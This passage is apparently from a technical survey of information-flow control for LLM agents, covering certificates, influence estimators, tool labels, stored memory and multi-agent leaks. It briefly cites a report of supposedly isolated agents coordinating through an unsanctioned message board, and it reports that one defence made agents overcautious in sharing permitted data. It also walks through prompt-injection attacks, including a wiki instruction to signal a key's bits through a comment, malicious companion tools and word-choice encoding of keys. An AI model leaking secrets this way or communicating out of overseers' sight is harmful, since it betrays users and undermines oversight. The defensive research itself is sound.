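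A filter could search each reply for the key, but it would miss a copy the service had encoded or split. The deployment broker avoids this by returning only a published code or "other". If the agent needs a longer reply, the developer has to trust the service or label the reply as secret, as FIDES did in the earlier run.

### Planning over data that the model does not read

A handle suits an API key because the model does not need to read the key itself. Private data is often different, since an agent cannot summarise a letter or judge a complaint without reading it. For some tasks, though, the model needs only a result computed from the data.

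*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about tables. The model receives the name of a file and 100 tools, such as one that computes the mean of a column. It cannot read the table or run its own code. A tool that selects rows saves them in a new file and returns only the file's name, which the model passes to the next tool as a handle for the data.

The benchmark has 2,063 questions on 114 tables, and the hard questions took the better models about 16 tool calls on average. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers for three of the 15 models. The last column gives the results when the models wrote Python code instead.

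| Model | Easy, tools | Medium, tools | Hard, tools | Hard, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.3 | 89.2 | 69.6 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.4 | 81.8 | 67.5 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.5 | 17.1 | 7.5 | 46.9 |

The comparison favours code because K and colleagues kept only questions that other models had answered consistently by writing code, and also gave the models that wrote code five sample rows. All 15 models were open-source and from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle long chains of calls better.

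Tool results can still reveal private data, so the developer has to decide which ones to release. A model could select one employee's row and ask for the mean salary, which is that employee's salary. Requiring every mean to cover at least ten people would not be enough. If ten employees earn 50,000 on average and adding an eleventh raises the average to 51,000, the eleventh earns 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000. K and colleagues acknowledge that enough queries can extract sensitive information, and they recommend running the model locally for highly confidential data.

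### Trimming arguments before sending them

When the model has to read private data, the host program can still remove what a tool does not need. In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the model sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital, although the service needs only the city. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models, the newest from 2024. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data, and 36% to 76% still did when the instructions told the models to protect privacy.

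ToolMinimize checks each call just before the host program sends it. It searches the arguments for private data, compares them with the tool's description, and then deletes, generalises, replaces or shortens whatever the tool can do without. To measure the effect, Li and Xu define the privacy cost of a call as

PC = Σ S × E × N

The sum covers every private item that the system detects. S is the item's sensitivity from 1 to 4, E is between 0.2 and 1 depending on how far the user can trust the recipient, and N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing all three with "New York, NY" reduces the total to 0.

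On 307 live calls, the system lowered the average cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. All the rewritten calls still had valid arguments, but that does not guarantee that a call completes its task. In a separate test that ran 20 tasks in full, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four needed a map, and the system had removed the address.

These reductions count only the data that ToolMinimize detects. Its standard form found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses, and anything it misses goes out unchanged. Splitting an item across two arguments also evaded detection, and Li and Xu exclude prompt injection from their claims. ToolMinimize is therefore useful against a model that shares too much by accident, but it cannot support a certificate.

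A developer who wanted a guarantee for the weather tool could have the host program accept only a city from a fixed list. With 1,024 cities on the list, a model controlled by an attacker could send at most ten bits through the argument of each call, whatever private data it had read.

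## Whether anyone can tell which part of the context shaped an output

A compiler can summarise a function by reading its code, but the only safe summary of a model call is that every input reaches the output. Under this rule, which FIDES uses by default, the deployment agent's harmless comment about a runtime version counts as secret once the key is in the context. If someone could show that the key did not affect the comment, the host program could publish the comment. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can show this reliably enough.

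Some of a model's input doesn't affect its output. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,083 pairs, each made up of a value that a program had inserted into a prompt and the model's output, and found that the value had no visible effect in 15.4% of them. *Sightline* reports 12% to 14% for a newer collection of programs. An agent's context probably contains more unused material, because it accumulates the results of every earlier step.

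An input can also influence an output without supporting it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out about tool results and decisions in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. Methods for finding the sources of a model's claims look for inputs that support those claims, but secrecy depends on which inputs influenced the output. The comment "looks fine" cites nothing in the key, yet it may reveal the key's first bit.

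### Removing the secret and running the model again

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of the documents that an answer needs. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer y from the full context C.
2. The host program picks a less restrictive label and removes every document that this label does not cover, which leaves a smaller context C′.
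3. The model scores how likely it would have been to write y from C′.
4. If the score is close enough to the original, the model writes a new answer from C′. The host program returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The score is perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises the model. For a text of n tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

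PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text the model was certain to write has a perplexity of 1. The smaller context C′ passes if PP(y | C′) − PP(y | C) ≤ λ, where the developer sets the tolerance λ.

The guarantee comes from the last step, which returns text from a run in which the model never received the removed documents. The score may be wrong, or an attacker may have manipulated it, but this can only make the answer worse, not put the secret into it.

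Returning the original answer y would be unsafe even if it passed the test. Siddiqui and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in one experiment. If the model is certain of its wording when it has the key, the perplexity is 1, and the perplexity without the key may be as high as 1.2. This allows log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits of hidden information per token, so a comment of about 490 tokens could encode a whole 128-bit key in its choice of words and still pass.

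Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama-2 models, which are now very old. The first test had 64 questions about invented people, each with 14 documents, which allow 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. When asked which documents they had used, the models were right 2% to 13% of the time.

The second test used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. The unreliable article was unnecessary for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the smaller model relaxed the label correctly for 57% of these. But in 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed. The third test used 40 agent conversations, and the label could be relaxed in 20 of them. The method relaxed the label in 17 or 19 of these, depending on the model, and relaxed at most two labels wrongly.

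In the agent test, the new answers matched the reference answers slightly better than the originals did. But the news and agent tests were about untrusted text, so they are weaker evidence of how well an agent would work without its secrets.

### What the choice of inputs can reveal

The rerun keeps the secret out of the new text, but the host program still uses the original answer to decide which documents to remove. That answer may depend on the secret, so the choice of documents may too.

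Suppose the wiki page tells the deployment agent to post an original poem if it has a key that begins with a letter, and "thanks" otherwise. If the key begins with a digit, the model writes "thanks". The smaller context predicts this well, so the host program runs the model again without the key and posts the result. If the key begins with a letter, the model writes a poem that the smaller context does not predict, so the host program keeps the secret label and blocks the comment. An outsider can therefore learn something about the key from whether a comment appears. With more labels to choose from, each run could reveal more.

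The host program can avoid this leak by choosing the inputs before the run. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a developer who knows the required label in advance can skip the search and retrieve only documents that the label permits. They compare their method to secure multi-execution, in which a system runs a program once for each security level and replaces inputs above that level with dummy values.

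For the deployment agent, one run could have the key and call only deploy. A second run, without the key, would make all the public calls and decide whether to comment. Changing the key could affect only the second run's timing, and only if that run had to wait for the first. As in the earlier design with two contexts, the second run can use the error code only if the developer declassifies it. The host program must also remove everything that the model wrote after reading the key, including the call to deploy.

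An estimate of influence can still help with this design. A developer could run the agent with fake keys, estimate which inputs the public calls normally need, and fix the list of those inputs before installing the real key. A bad estimate would then produce poor comments, but the list could not reveal the real key because it was written first.

### Judging influence from the text

Other methods keep the original output and try to judge whether a given input influenced it. Xu and colleagues developed 24 labels for what a model may do with an inserted value, such as copying it, translating it, reducing it to a yes or no, or turning it into code. Four of the labels mean that the value had no effect because the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused the request. A language model assigned the labels, and two of the researchers largely agreed with it on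 a sample of 200 pairs.

They then tested whether the labels help find dangerous flows in 62 Python files. They used 353 pairs, each consisting of an inserted value and a risky operation, such as running a command. Human reviewers decided that an attacker who controlled the value could affect the operation in 110 pairs and could not in the other 243. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1.

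| Method | Misses out of 110 | False alarms out of 243 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that every value reaches the operation | 0 | 243 | 0.475 |
| Labels alone | 2 | 204 | 0.512 |
| A second model reads the code, prompt and output | 22 | 28 | 0.779 |
| A second model also reads the labels | 32 | 9 | 0.792 |
| Labels first, then a second model checks the code | 14 | 2 | 0.923 |

The F1 of 0.923 comes mostly from the second model, which checked whether the output could reach the operation through ordinary code. The labels removed only 41 of the 353 pairs, and two of those removals were wrong. In both, the labelling model marked a value as ignored although it affected the output indirectly, for example by changing the style of the generated code. Each label also describes only one output, so a value that had no effect in one run may still affect the output in another.

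*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. It records where each piece of text came from, including text the agent stored in one session and retrieved in another. For each risky tool call, it first searches the arguments for copied phrases and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the suspect text. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent to test this prediction.

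Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of which had a flow from a source to a sink. They ran each scenario five times and took the majority result. For comparison, they used a version of FIDES that looks for a path between the two tools.

| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint's errors | Baseline's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or reworded text | 130 | 8 misses | 44 misses |
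| Text carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 2 misses | 25 misses |
| Implicit control flow | 40 | 3 misses | 23 misses |
| Source and sink both used, but no flow | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| Output on the same topic as the source, but no flow | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |
| Output that the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms |
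| Clean runs | 40 | None | None |

NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It found 37 of 40 implicit flows and almost never raised an alarm just because an agent had used both tools. But it wrongly flagged every output that merely shared a topic with the source. The deployment agent's comment is on the same topic as the configuration, so NeuroTaint might wrongly flag it too.

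The baseline's results are weak evidence about FIDES. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, whereas FIDES's default rule would have labelled everything the model wrote after reading the source.

NeuroTaint can help someone investigate a leak, but only after the agent has posted the comment. Its threat model also excludes hidden encodings, such as letters swapped for lookalike characters. An attacker who controls a model that has read a key could use this kind of encoding.

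FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, checks each message before it is sent. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing call and keeps a list of the protected records that the agent has read. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares those records with the proposed message. This model does not receive the agent's conversation, so an attacker cannot change its decision by making the request sound like routine work.

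The paper includes a proof that a message derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the separate model wrongly approves it. The proof guarantees that the check takes place, but it does not establish whether the model can recognise everything derived from a record.

Across eight test attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of five rival defences. This result depended on the separate model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agents completed no tasks. With a rule that allowed every such message, one attack leaked 24.9% of the items instead of 0.5%.

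Agents using FlowSeal were also overcautious. When the owner of a record was willing to share it, they delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences. This was mainly because agents using FlowSeal asked for permission less often.

The checker fails mostly on paraphrases. The paper also warns that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. A comment such as "looks fine" is even harder to catch, because comparing it with the key reveals no connection. The checker also has to read text from an agent that an attacker may have influenced, so the message could contain instructions aimed at the checker, but the tests did not cover prompt injection.

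### Judging influence from inside the model

Someone who can inspect a model's internal calculations has more evidence than someone who sees only its text. Most language models are transformers, in which an operation called attention carries information from one position in the text to later ones. Attention gives each earlier position a weight, which measures how much the model reads from it. *Sightline* includes computer-checked proofs about what these weights can show.

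One proof supports the approach. If no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, a small change to the input cannot affect the output. In practice, however, models read every input at least slightly, and another proof shows that a tiny weight does not make an input safe to ignore. Let u be a number that represents the secret, and let the attention weight on the secret be

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u))

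If u = −1, the weight is about 0.000000002, so the secret appears to have no effect on the output. If u = 1, the weight is almost 1 and the output changes. The output therefore depends on u even in the run where the weight is near zero. Denning's two-variable example of an implicit flow has the same property.

Measuring small changes has a similar weakness. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) describes a measure of how strongly a stretch of text influences a model's output. *Sightline* proves that measures of this kind shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of its answer, even if the secret determines that answer. Removing one piece of text can also mislead, because another copy may remain. In the deployment agent's basic loop, the key appears in both the result of read_config and the call to deploy, so removing only one copy might not change the output.

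These proofs show that such models can exist, but they do not show that any particular trained model behaves this way. Because such models are possible, a faint signal does not prove that an input had no effect.

*Sightline* therefore presents a tool with a stated miss rate. The tool learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, and gives each input a score. To set the threshold, the researchers take one known flow from each of n groups of related programs and rank the flows by score. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, it is the tenth lowest. A new flow from the same population then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold.

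The researchers tested the tool on four models, with programs from 2,103 groups that it had not seen in training. Three other language models judged which inputs had affected each output. At the 1% setting, the tool missed about 1% of real flows and cleared 43.9% to 65.6% of the inputs that had no effect. The best of seven earlier methods cleared 22.4% to 37.7% at the same setting.

That miss rate is an average, and the rate is higher for some outputs. In another test on one of the models, the researchers set the overall miss rate to 5%. Among the fifth of outputs where the model was most certain, the miss rate was 10.1%. A choice between "looks fine" and "looks wrong" could easily be one of those outputs.

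### How an attacker can use the misses

A low miss rate here does not establish soundness, and neither do the recall figures for the tools that look for likely leaks. If a checker missed 1% of leaks at random, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it in 100 independent attempts. A real attacker can do much better by finding a wording that works and reusing it. The calibration in *Sightline* does not cover this, because it depends on new cases resembling the earlier ones, and an attacker can choose cases that do not.

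*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports tests of a rival defence that told the agent to verify who was asking and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. An automated search had developed this defence by repeatedly improving both attacks and defences. The defence leaked 1.9% and 3.0% of the sensitive items against two of the search's own attacks, but between 43.8% and 75.6% against three new attacks in the same scenarios. In the most successful one, the attacker gave the agent a list of true and false facts about someone and asked it to delete the false ones. The agent disclosed the true facts by leaving them on the list.

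FlowSeal leaked only 2.3% of the items under that attack, but its own designers invented the attack. Nobody has yet reported how FlowSeal or the other estimators here perform against other attackers who study them and search for weaknesses. Their low miss rates are therefore good evidence about accidental leaks but weak evidence about deliberate ones.

### What would settle the question

Better tests would need a more reliable way to establish whether a flow occurred. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the whole chain from an agent's sources to its final output. NeuroTaint's benchmark labels each scenario by its design, so a scenario counts as a flow even if a stronger model ignores the injected instruction. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, but the figures do not show how many of the extra misses were flows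 that actually occurred.

Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the same agent thousands of different random keys, letting attackers who know how the estimator works write the web pages, and publishing only the outputs that the estimator clears. A separate program would try to reconstruct the keys from those outputs. If it did better than chance, the estimator would have missed a flow, and nobody would need to judge what had "shaped" the text. If it failed, the estimator would have withstood those attackers, but others might still get past it.

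A certificate based on estimated influence would need a proof that, for the particular model, any output the estimator clears would have been the same, or equally likely, for every possible key and every page an attacker could write. No one appears to have such a proof for a model large enough to run a useful agent. *Sightline* shows that faint attention or a weak response to small changes in a single run cannot provide one.

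If the developer chooses the inputs in advance, rerunning the agent without the secret does not require this proof. It is still unclear how much work an agent can do under this restriction. Researchers could measure this by giving current models ordinary office and coding tasks, producing every public output from a context without secrets, and counting the tasks the agents no longer complete.

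## What a certificate must assume about tools, memory and other agents

A proof that a key never reaches a forbidden place covers only the places on its list. For the deployment agent, the list had five tools and the final answer. If the deploy tool also sends usage statistics to its developer, or the host program saves the conversation for next week's run, the key can leak even though the proof is correct. Moon and Varshney explicitly assume that there are no such unlisted paths, which they call effect exclusivity, and the other methods need a similar assumption.

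Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a complete list of sinks for an agent that uses other people's tools. In Zhang's Agent libOS, the host program keeps a registry of sinks and, by default, treats any destination missing from it as untrusted and unable to receive sensitive data. A forgotten sink then causes a refusal instead of a leak, provided that every route out passes through the host program. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, expect guarantees mainly for agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general assistant.

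The MCP maintainers are more doubtful. They point out in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to get it from network controls or a sandbox.

### What a tool's description leaves out

An MCP server sends the host program a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. It may also send four hints about how a tool behaves.

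| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

A missing hint about a tool's behavior defaults to the worst case, which is sensible, but many servers send no hints at all. A server's operator can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) therefore requires host programs to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

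A tool's read-only hint can be true even if the tool leaks a secret. The tool fetch_page changes nothing, so its developer could correctly mark it as read-only, but a key in the web address still reaches the website's owner. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests that the host program may run a read-only tool freely if the tool deals only with a closed system, but that all the tool's arguments must be public if it contacts the outside world.

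The list of tools can also change. A server may add a tool at any time, and it should then notify subscribed host programs. A certificate does not cover tools added after it was issued, so the host program has to compare the current definitions with the certified ones before using the tools.

A tool's definition can mark an argument for copying into the header of the network request, where proxies along the way can read it. The standard advises developers not to mark keys or passwords. An analysis of the tool's code alone would miss this exit because the host program makes the copy.

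### Analysing the tool's code

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, take the facts about a tool from its code instead of its description. Their example is a tool whose description says only that it writes a file:

```
write_file(path, content):
    metrics.send("write_file", length(content))
    write content to path
```

The second line sends the length of the file to an outside server. An analysis of the code finds every such effect and lists the inputs that may influence it:

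```
input(path)    -> file write
input(content) -> file write
input(content) -> network write
```

Adam and colleagues call this list a synopsis. It resembles a method summary in escape analysis, but it records effects on the outside world instead of references. It also over-approximates, because the last line would be the same if the tool sent the whole file.

The synopsis cannot show which file the tool will write to, because the path arrives only with the call. If the user allowed writing in just one folder, a host program that relied on the synopsis alone would have to refuse every call to the tool. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox. With every call, the host program sends a policy, such as the permitted folder, and the sandbox blocks any effect that violates the policy. A second analysis checks that no effect bypasses the sandboxes and that the tool's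 code cannot alter the policy.

Adam and colleagues tried this on a real tool server with three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one, a user asks the agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. The harmful version of the file contains an API key. Each call is reasonable by itself, but Claude Haiku 4.5 published the key when nothing prevented it.

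| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The test covered only six recorded sessions, and the researchers supplied the policies themselves. In the GitHub scenario, the policy already accounted for the key in the settings file. The results show that the method can enforce a good policy on a third-party tool, but developers still need to write or obtain that policy.

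The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use. The analysis covers only the tool's own code, not shell commands, databases or web services. The prototype can permit or forbid a whole web domain, but it cannot distinguish reading a page from posting on the same site. If the deployment agent's documentation and issue page shared a domain, permission to read the documentation would also allow posting on the issue page.

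A remote tool's server may run a different program from the one the developer analysed. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which security hardware on the server produces signed evidence of which program is running. The user then has to trust the hardware's maker. The method also relies on the tool developer to add the sandboxes and run the analysis.

### Labels that come with the data

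Some leaks happen without a faulty tool. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleague, giving the treatment as the reason. The calendar and email tools both work as described.

Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP require every server to label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its results. The host program could then block private data from flowing to any tool that writes to the outside. If a label were "unsure", the host would ask the user.

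Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model in Alloy, a language whose checker tries every possible run up to a chosen size. Without any rules, the checker quickly found a run that put private data in an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the people invited. The check used a simplified description of the tools, so it does not cover their code or runs beyond the size limit. It also assumed that every label was correct. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably rely on labels for its own tools, but an open market would need something more, such as certified labels. They suggest that people may eventually be able to check some labels against a tool's code, which is close to what Adam and colleagues do with their synopses.

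The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet require trust and sensitivity labels. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for them, but MCP's documentation still listed the proposal as a draft in July 2026. In the meantime, Microsoft sends labels in MCP's existing general metadata field, and GitHub's server attaches them if the user turns the feature on. Microsoft says that support for the labels in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental, does not cover all of GitHub's tools and does not extend to other servers.

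GitHub's label definitions on pkg.go.dev show how much judgement it takes to label tool results. A list of releases from a public project is public unless one of them is a draft, which only people with write access can see. Security alerts are always private, partly because an alert about an exposed key may contain the key. If a search returns both public and private items, the whole result is private, because the agent could copy any part of it once the result is in its context. People had to work out each rule by hand, and a mistake in one would mislabel every result of that kind.

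One rule leaves a small leak by treating an empty search result as public, on the grounds that it contains no data. Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to search the user's private projects for a phrase and then post "thanks" on a public page. If the search finds nothing, the context stays public and the comment appears. If it finds a match, the context becomes private and the host program blocks the comment. An outsider can therefore learn whether the phrase occurs, and could repeat the search with other phrases.

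### Tools that collect data from other tools

In common agent frameworks, one tool cannot directly read another tool's results, but the model can read them all and may copy them into the arguments of the next call. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026) examines how a malicious tool can exploit this. The tool's description presents it as a useful companion to a popular tool, so the model calls the two together and passes data from the task to the malicious one.

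They built a program that writes such companion tools and tested it against 66 real tools from two collections. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of five attempts.

| Collection | Tools tested | Malicious tool got itself called | Malicious tool collected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| Total | 66 | 50 (76%) | 48 (73%) |

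The agents used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may be harder to fool. The attack also assumes that a developer has given the agent a malicious tool. This can easily happen by accident, because developers often import tools in bundles and some public collections do not review submissions. Even a review may not help, since a tool can later load a new description from the tool developer's server.

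If someone gives the deployment agent a tool falsely described as validating settings before each deployment, the model may well send it the whole configuration, including the key. A label check would block the call if the developer had decided which tools may receive the key, because the new tool would not be among them. The check would not block it if the host program took that permission from the tool's own declaration. ACE keeps the false description from affecting the plan by having the model plan before it reads any descriptions.

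### Secrets in stored memory

An agent's stored notes resemble a static field in Java because they outlast the run that wrote them. A certificate for a single run might treat the notes as internal because nobody outside reads them during that run, but a later run may load them under different rules.

Suppose the deployment agent writes a note on Monday about what the configuration contained, including the key. On Friday, an agent that answers questions on the public issue page loads the same notes. The key can then end up on the issue page even if both agents' certificates are correct. Monday's certificate is correct because no forbidden tool received the key, and Friday's may be correct if it covers only the secrets that arrive through read_config.

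The simplest remedy is to treat the notes as a sink and forbid writing to them once the key is in the context. The alternative is to store a label with each note, as SPA does with its stored results. Agent libOS also does this, and its ordinary memory tools give the model no way to lower a label. A proof about many sessions then needs the invariant that each note that may contain the key has a secret label at the start of every session. The proof can assume this at the start of a session and must show that it still holds at the end. Every program that can write to the notes must preserve the invariant, including any tool that can edit the file directly.

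Stored labels can go out of date. If a label names the people who may read a note, one of them may leave the company before the next session. GitHub's labels contain only the word "private", and the host program looks up the current readers when the agent tries to send the data. Similarly, restoring an old copy of an agent in Agent libOS does not bring back permissions withdrawn since the copy was made.

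A note may also contain an instruction for the agent to follow later. Adam and colleagues point out that it may then be hard to tell which user gave the instruction, and so what the agent is allowed to do in response. They leave this problem open.

Tools can also store data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. MCP advises servers that do this to return a handle, which the model passes back later. If the server does not check who is calling, anyone who knows the handle can use it. The handle is then itself a secret, and unlike the name deploy-key, it would be useful to an attacker who found it in a comment.

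An operator can make old notes that contain an API key harmless by replacing the key, but a note about a customer's illness stays sensitive for as long as it exists.

### Messages between agents

Messages between agents partly resemble thread escape, in which another thread may access an object. If several agents share notes or files, the others can access whatever one agent writes there, like an object in a static field. A helper agent may also keep running after the agent that started it has stopped, so secrets can remain in the helper's context.

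The parallel fails when the helper restates what it has read. The compiler can follow a reference from thread to thread because the reference stays the same. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, note that when one agent delegates work to another, its message restates the task in the model's own words. Such a message contains no reference to follow and perhaps no exact copy of the secret to search for.

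The secret need not appear in the message at all. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain of agents, each with private data that the others cannot access. An agent's output can still depend on its private data, and later agents reuse that output. The paper measures the leak by mutual information, which for a secret S and an output O is

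I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

where H(S) is an outsider's uncertainty about the secret in bits, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the output. If the two are independent, the mutual information is 0.

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on restatement. If the second agent learns about S only through the first agent's output O₁, then its own output O₂ satisfies

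I(S; O₂) ≤ I(S; O₁)

Rephrasing by later agents cannot restore information that a message never contained. The five-bit limit on each of the deployment agent's error codes therefore still holds after a helper rewords the message, unless the helper has another source of information, such as shared notes.

### How often agents share too much with each other

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with private records and a list of the fields the agents needed to share. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent gave the user a harmless confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent.

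| Where unnecessary private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, several agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these places, several agents | 68.9% |

Splitting the work among several agents made private data less common in final answers, but it appeared somewhere in more of the runs. In 41.7% of the runs, it appeared only in messages or memory, so someone who checked only final answers would have missed about three in five of the leaking runs. These figures include sharing between agents of the same company, which may never harm anyone. Even so, a certificate cannot safely assume that agents pass on only what a task requires. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current.

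Ogundoyin and Ikram changed how the agents were connected in 485 of these tasks. They tracked one protected value in each task and recorded whether it reached an agent that was not in the original two-agent version. The ranges cover runs with and without an attacker.

| Arrangement | Runs in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0%, because there are no added agents |
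| A coordinator with six workers | 34.4% to 38.6% |
| Four to ten agents, all in direct contact | 43.1% to 47.8% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% to 52.2% |

The share of runs with any forbidden disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The arrangement mostly affected who received the value. The software framework made a larger difference, with leak rates up to 150 times higher in one framework than in another, so these percentages do not predict what another system would do. Agents disclosed a value 25.9% of the time when asked to confirm it, compared with under 3% for every other type of message.

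Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for secrets that someone could work out only by combining what two agents had seen. They confirmed none in 172,949 pairs, so agents that leak by accident seem mainly to state the secret outright. The result is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because none of the agents was trying to hide a secret in harmless text.

They then built a filter that checks who will receive each message and alters only the values the recipient may not have. It reduced the rate of forbidden disclosures from 96.7% to 29.3% while preserving 94.1% of the permitted ones. Removing every sensitive value prevented about as many leaks but preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures. In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, the filter had failed to recognise the value. The filter would make accidental leaks rarer, but it could not support a certificate.

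A host program that controls both agents can do better by keeping labels on messages, since it can do this without recognising the secret in them. In Agent libOS, a message keeps the labels of its sender's data, and the receiving agent must have permission for data with those labels. A helper therefore cannot remove a label by rewriting the text. If someone else runs the helper, this protection ends when the message arrives. Zhang does not claim that the system can stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

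These measures cover only the channels that somebody has listed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on an incident at OpenAI, describes supposedly isolated agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board.

### A checklist for the deployment agent

Take the version of the deployment agent that passes only an error code from its first context, which holds the key, to its second, which has the public tools, including ask_helper. Suppose the agent also keeps notes between sessions. Its certificate depends on at least these assumptions:

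| Assumption | Kind of check | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Once the key arrives, the host program runs only read_config and deploy until it discards the context | Machine | Prove it from the host program's code |
| Only a code from the published list enters the second context | Machine | Include it in the same proof |
| The host program writes nothing from the first context to notes or logs | Machine | Follow the data through the host program and its libraries |
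| The tools and their descriptions are the certified ones | Machine | Compare the definitions before every run and stop if any has changed |
| The deploy tool sends the key only to the hosting company | Machine, if the code is available | Analyse the code and block all other addresses |
| The key is the only secret in the configuration | Inspection | Have a person review every field |
| The error codes are safe to publish | Inspection | Have a person read all 32 |
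| The labels and permissions match what the company wants | Inspection | Have someone other than their author review them |
| A remote tool runs the code that its developer analysed | Trust | Attestation moves the trust to the hardware's maker |
| The hosting company does not pass on the key | Trust | Limit the harm with a short-lived key for one project |
| The operating system, sandbox and proof checker work correctly | Trust | Use well-tested ones and install repairs promptly |
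| The sandbox has no unlisted way out | Partly inspection, mostly trust | Review shared caches, files and network services, and try to break out |

Notes and logs from before the certificate may still contain the key, so the operator should issue a new key just before the first certified run.

The helper agent adds no assumption about the key here, because it receives messages only from the second context. If the developer let the first context call ask_helper too, the certificate would have to cover the helper's tools, its memory and every agent it contacts. If another company ran the helper, the developer would probably have to take all of that on trust.
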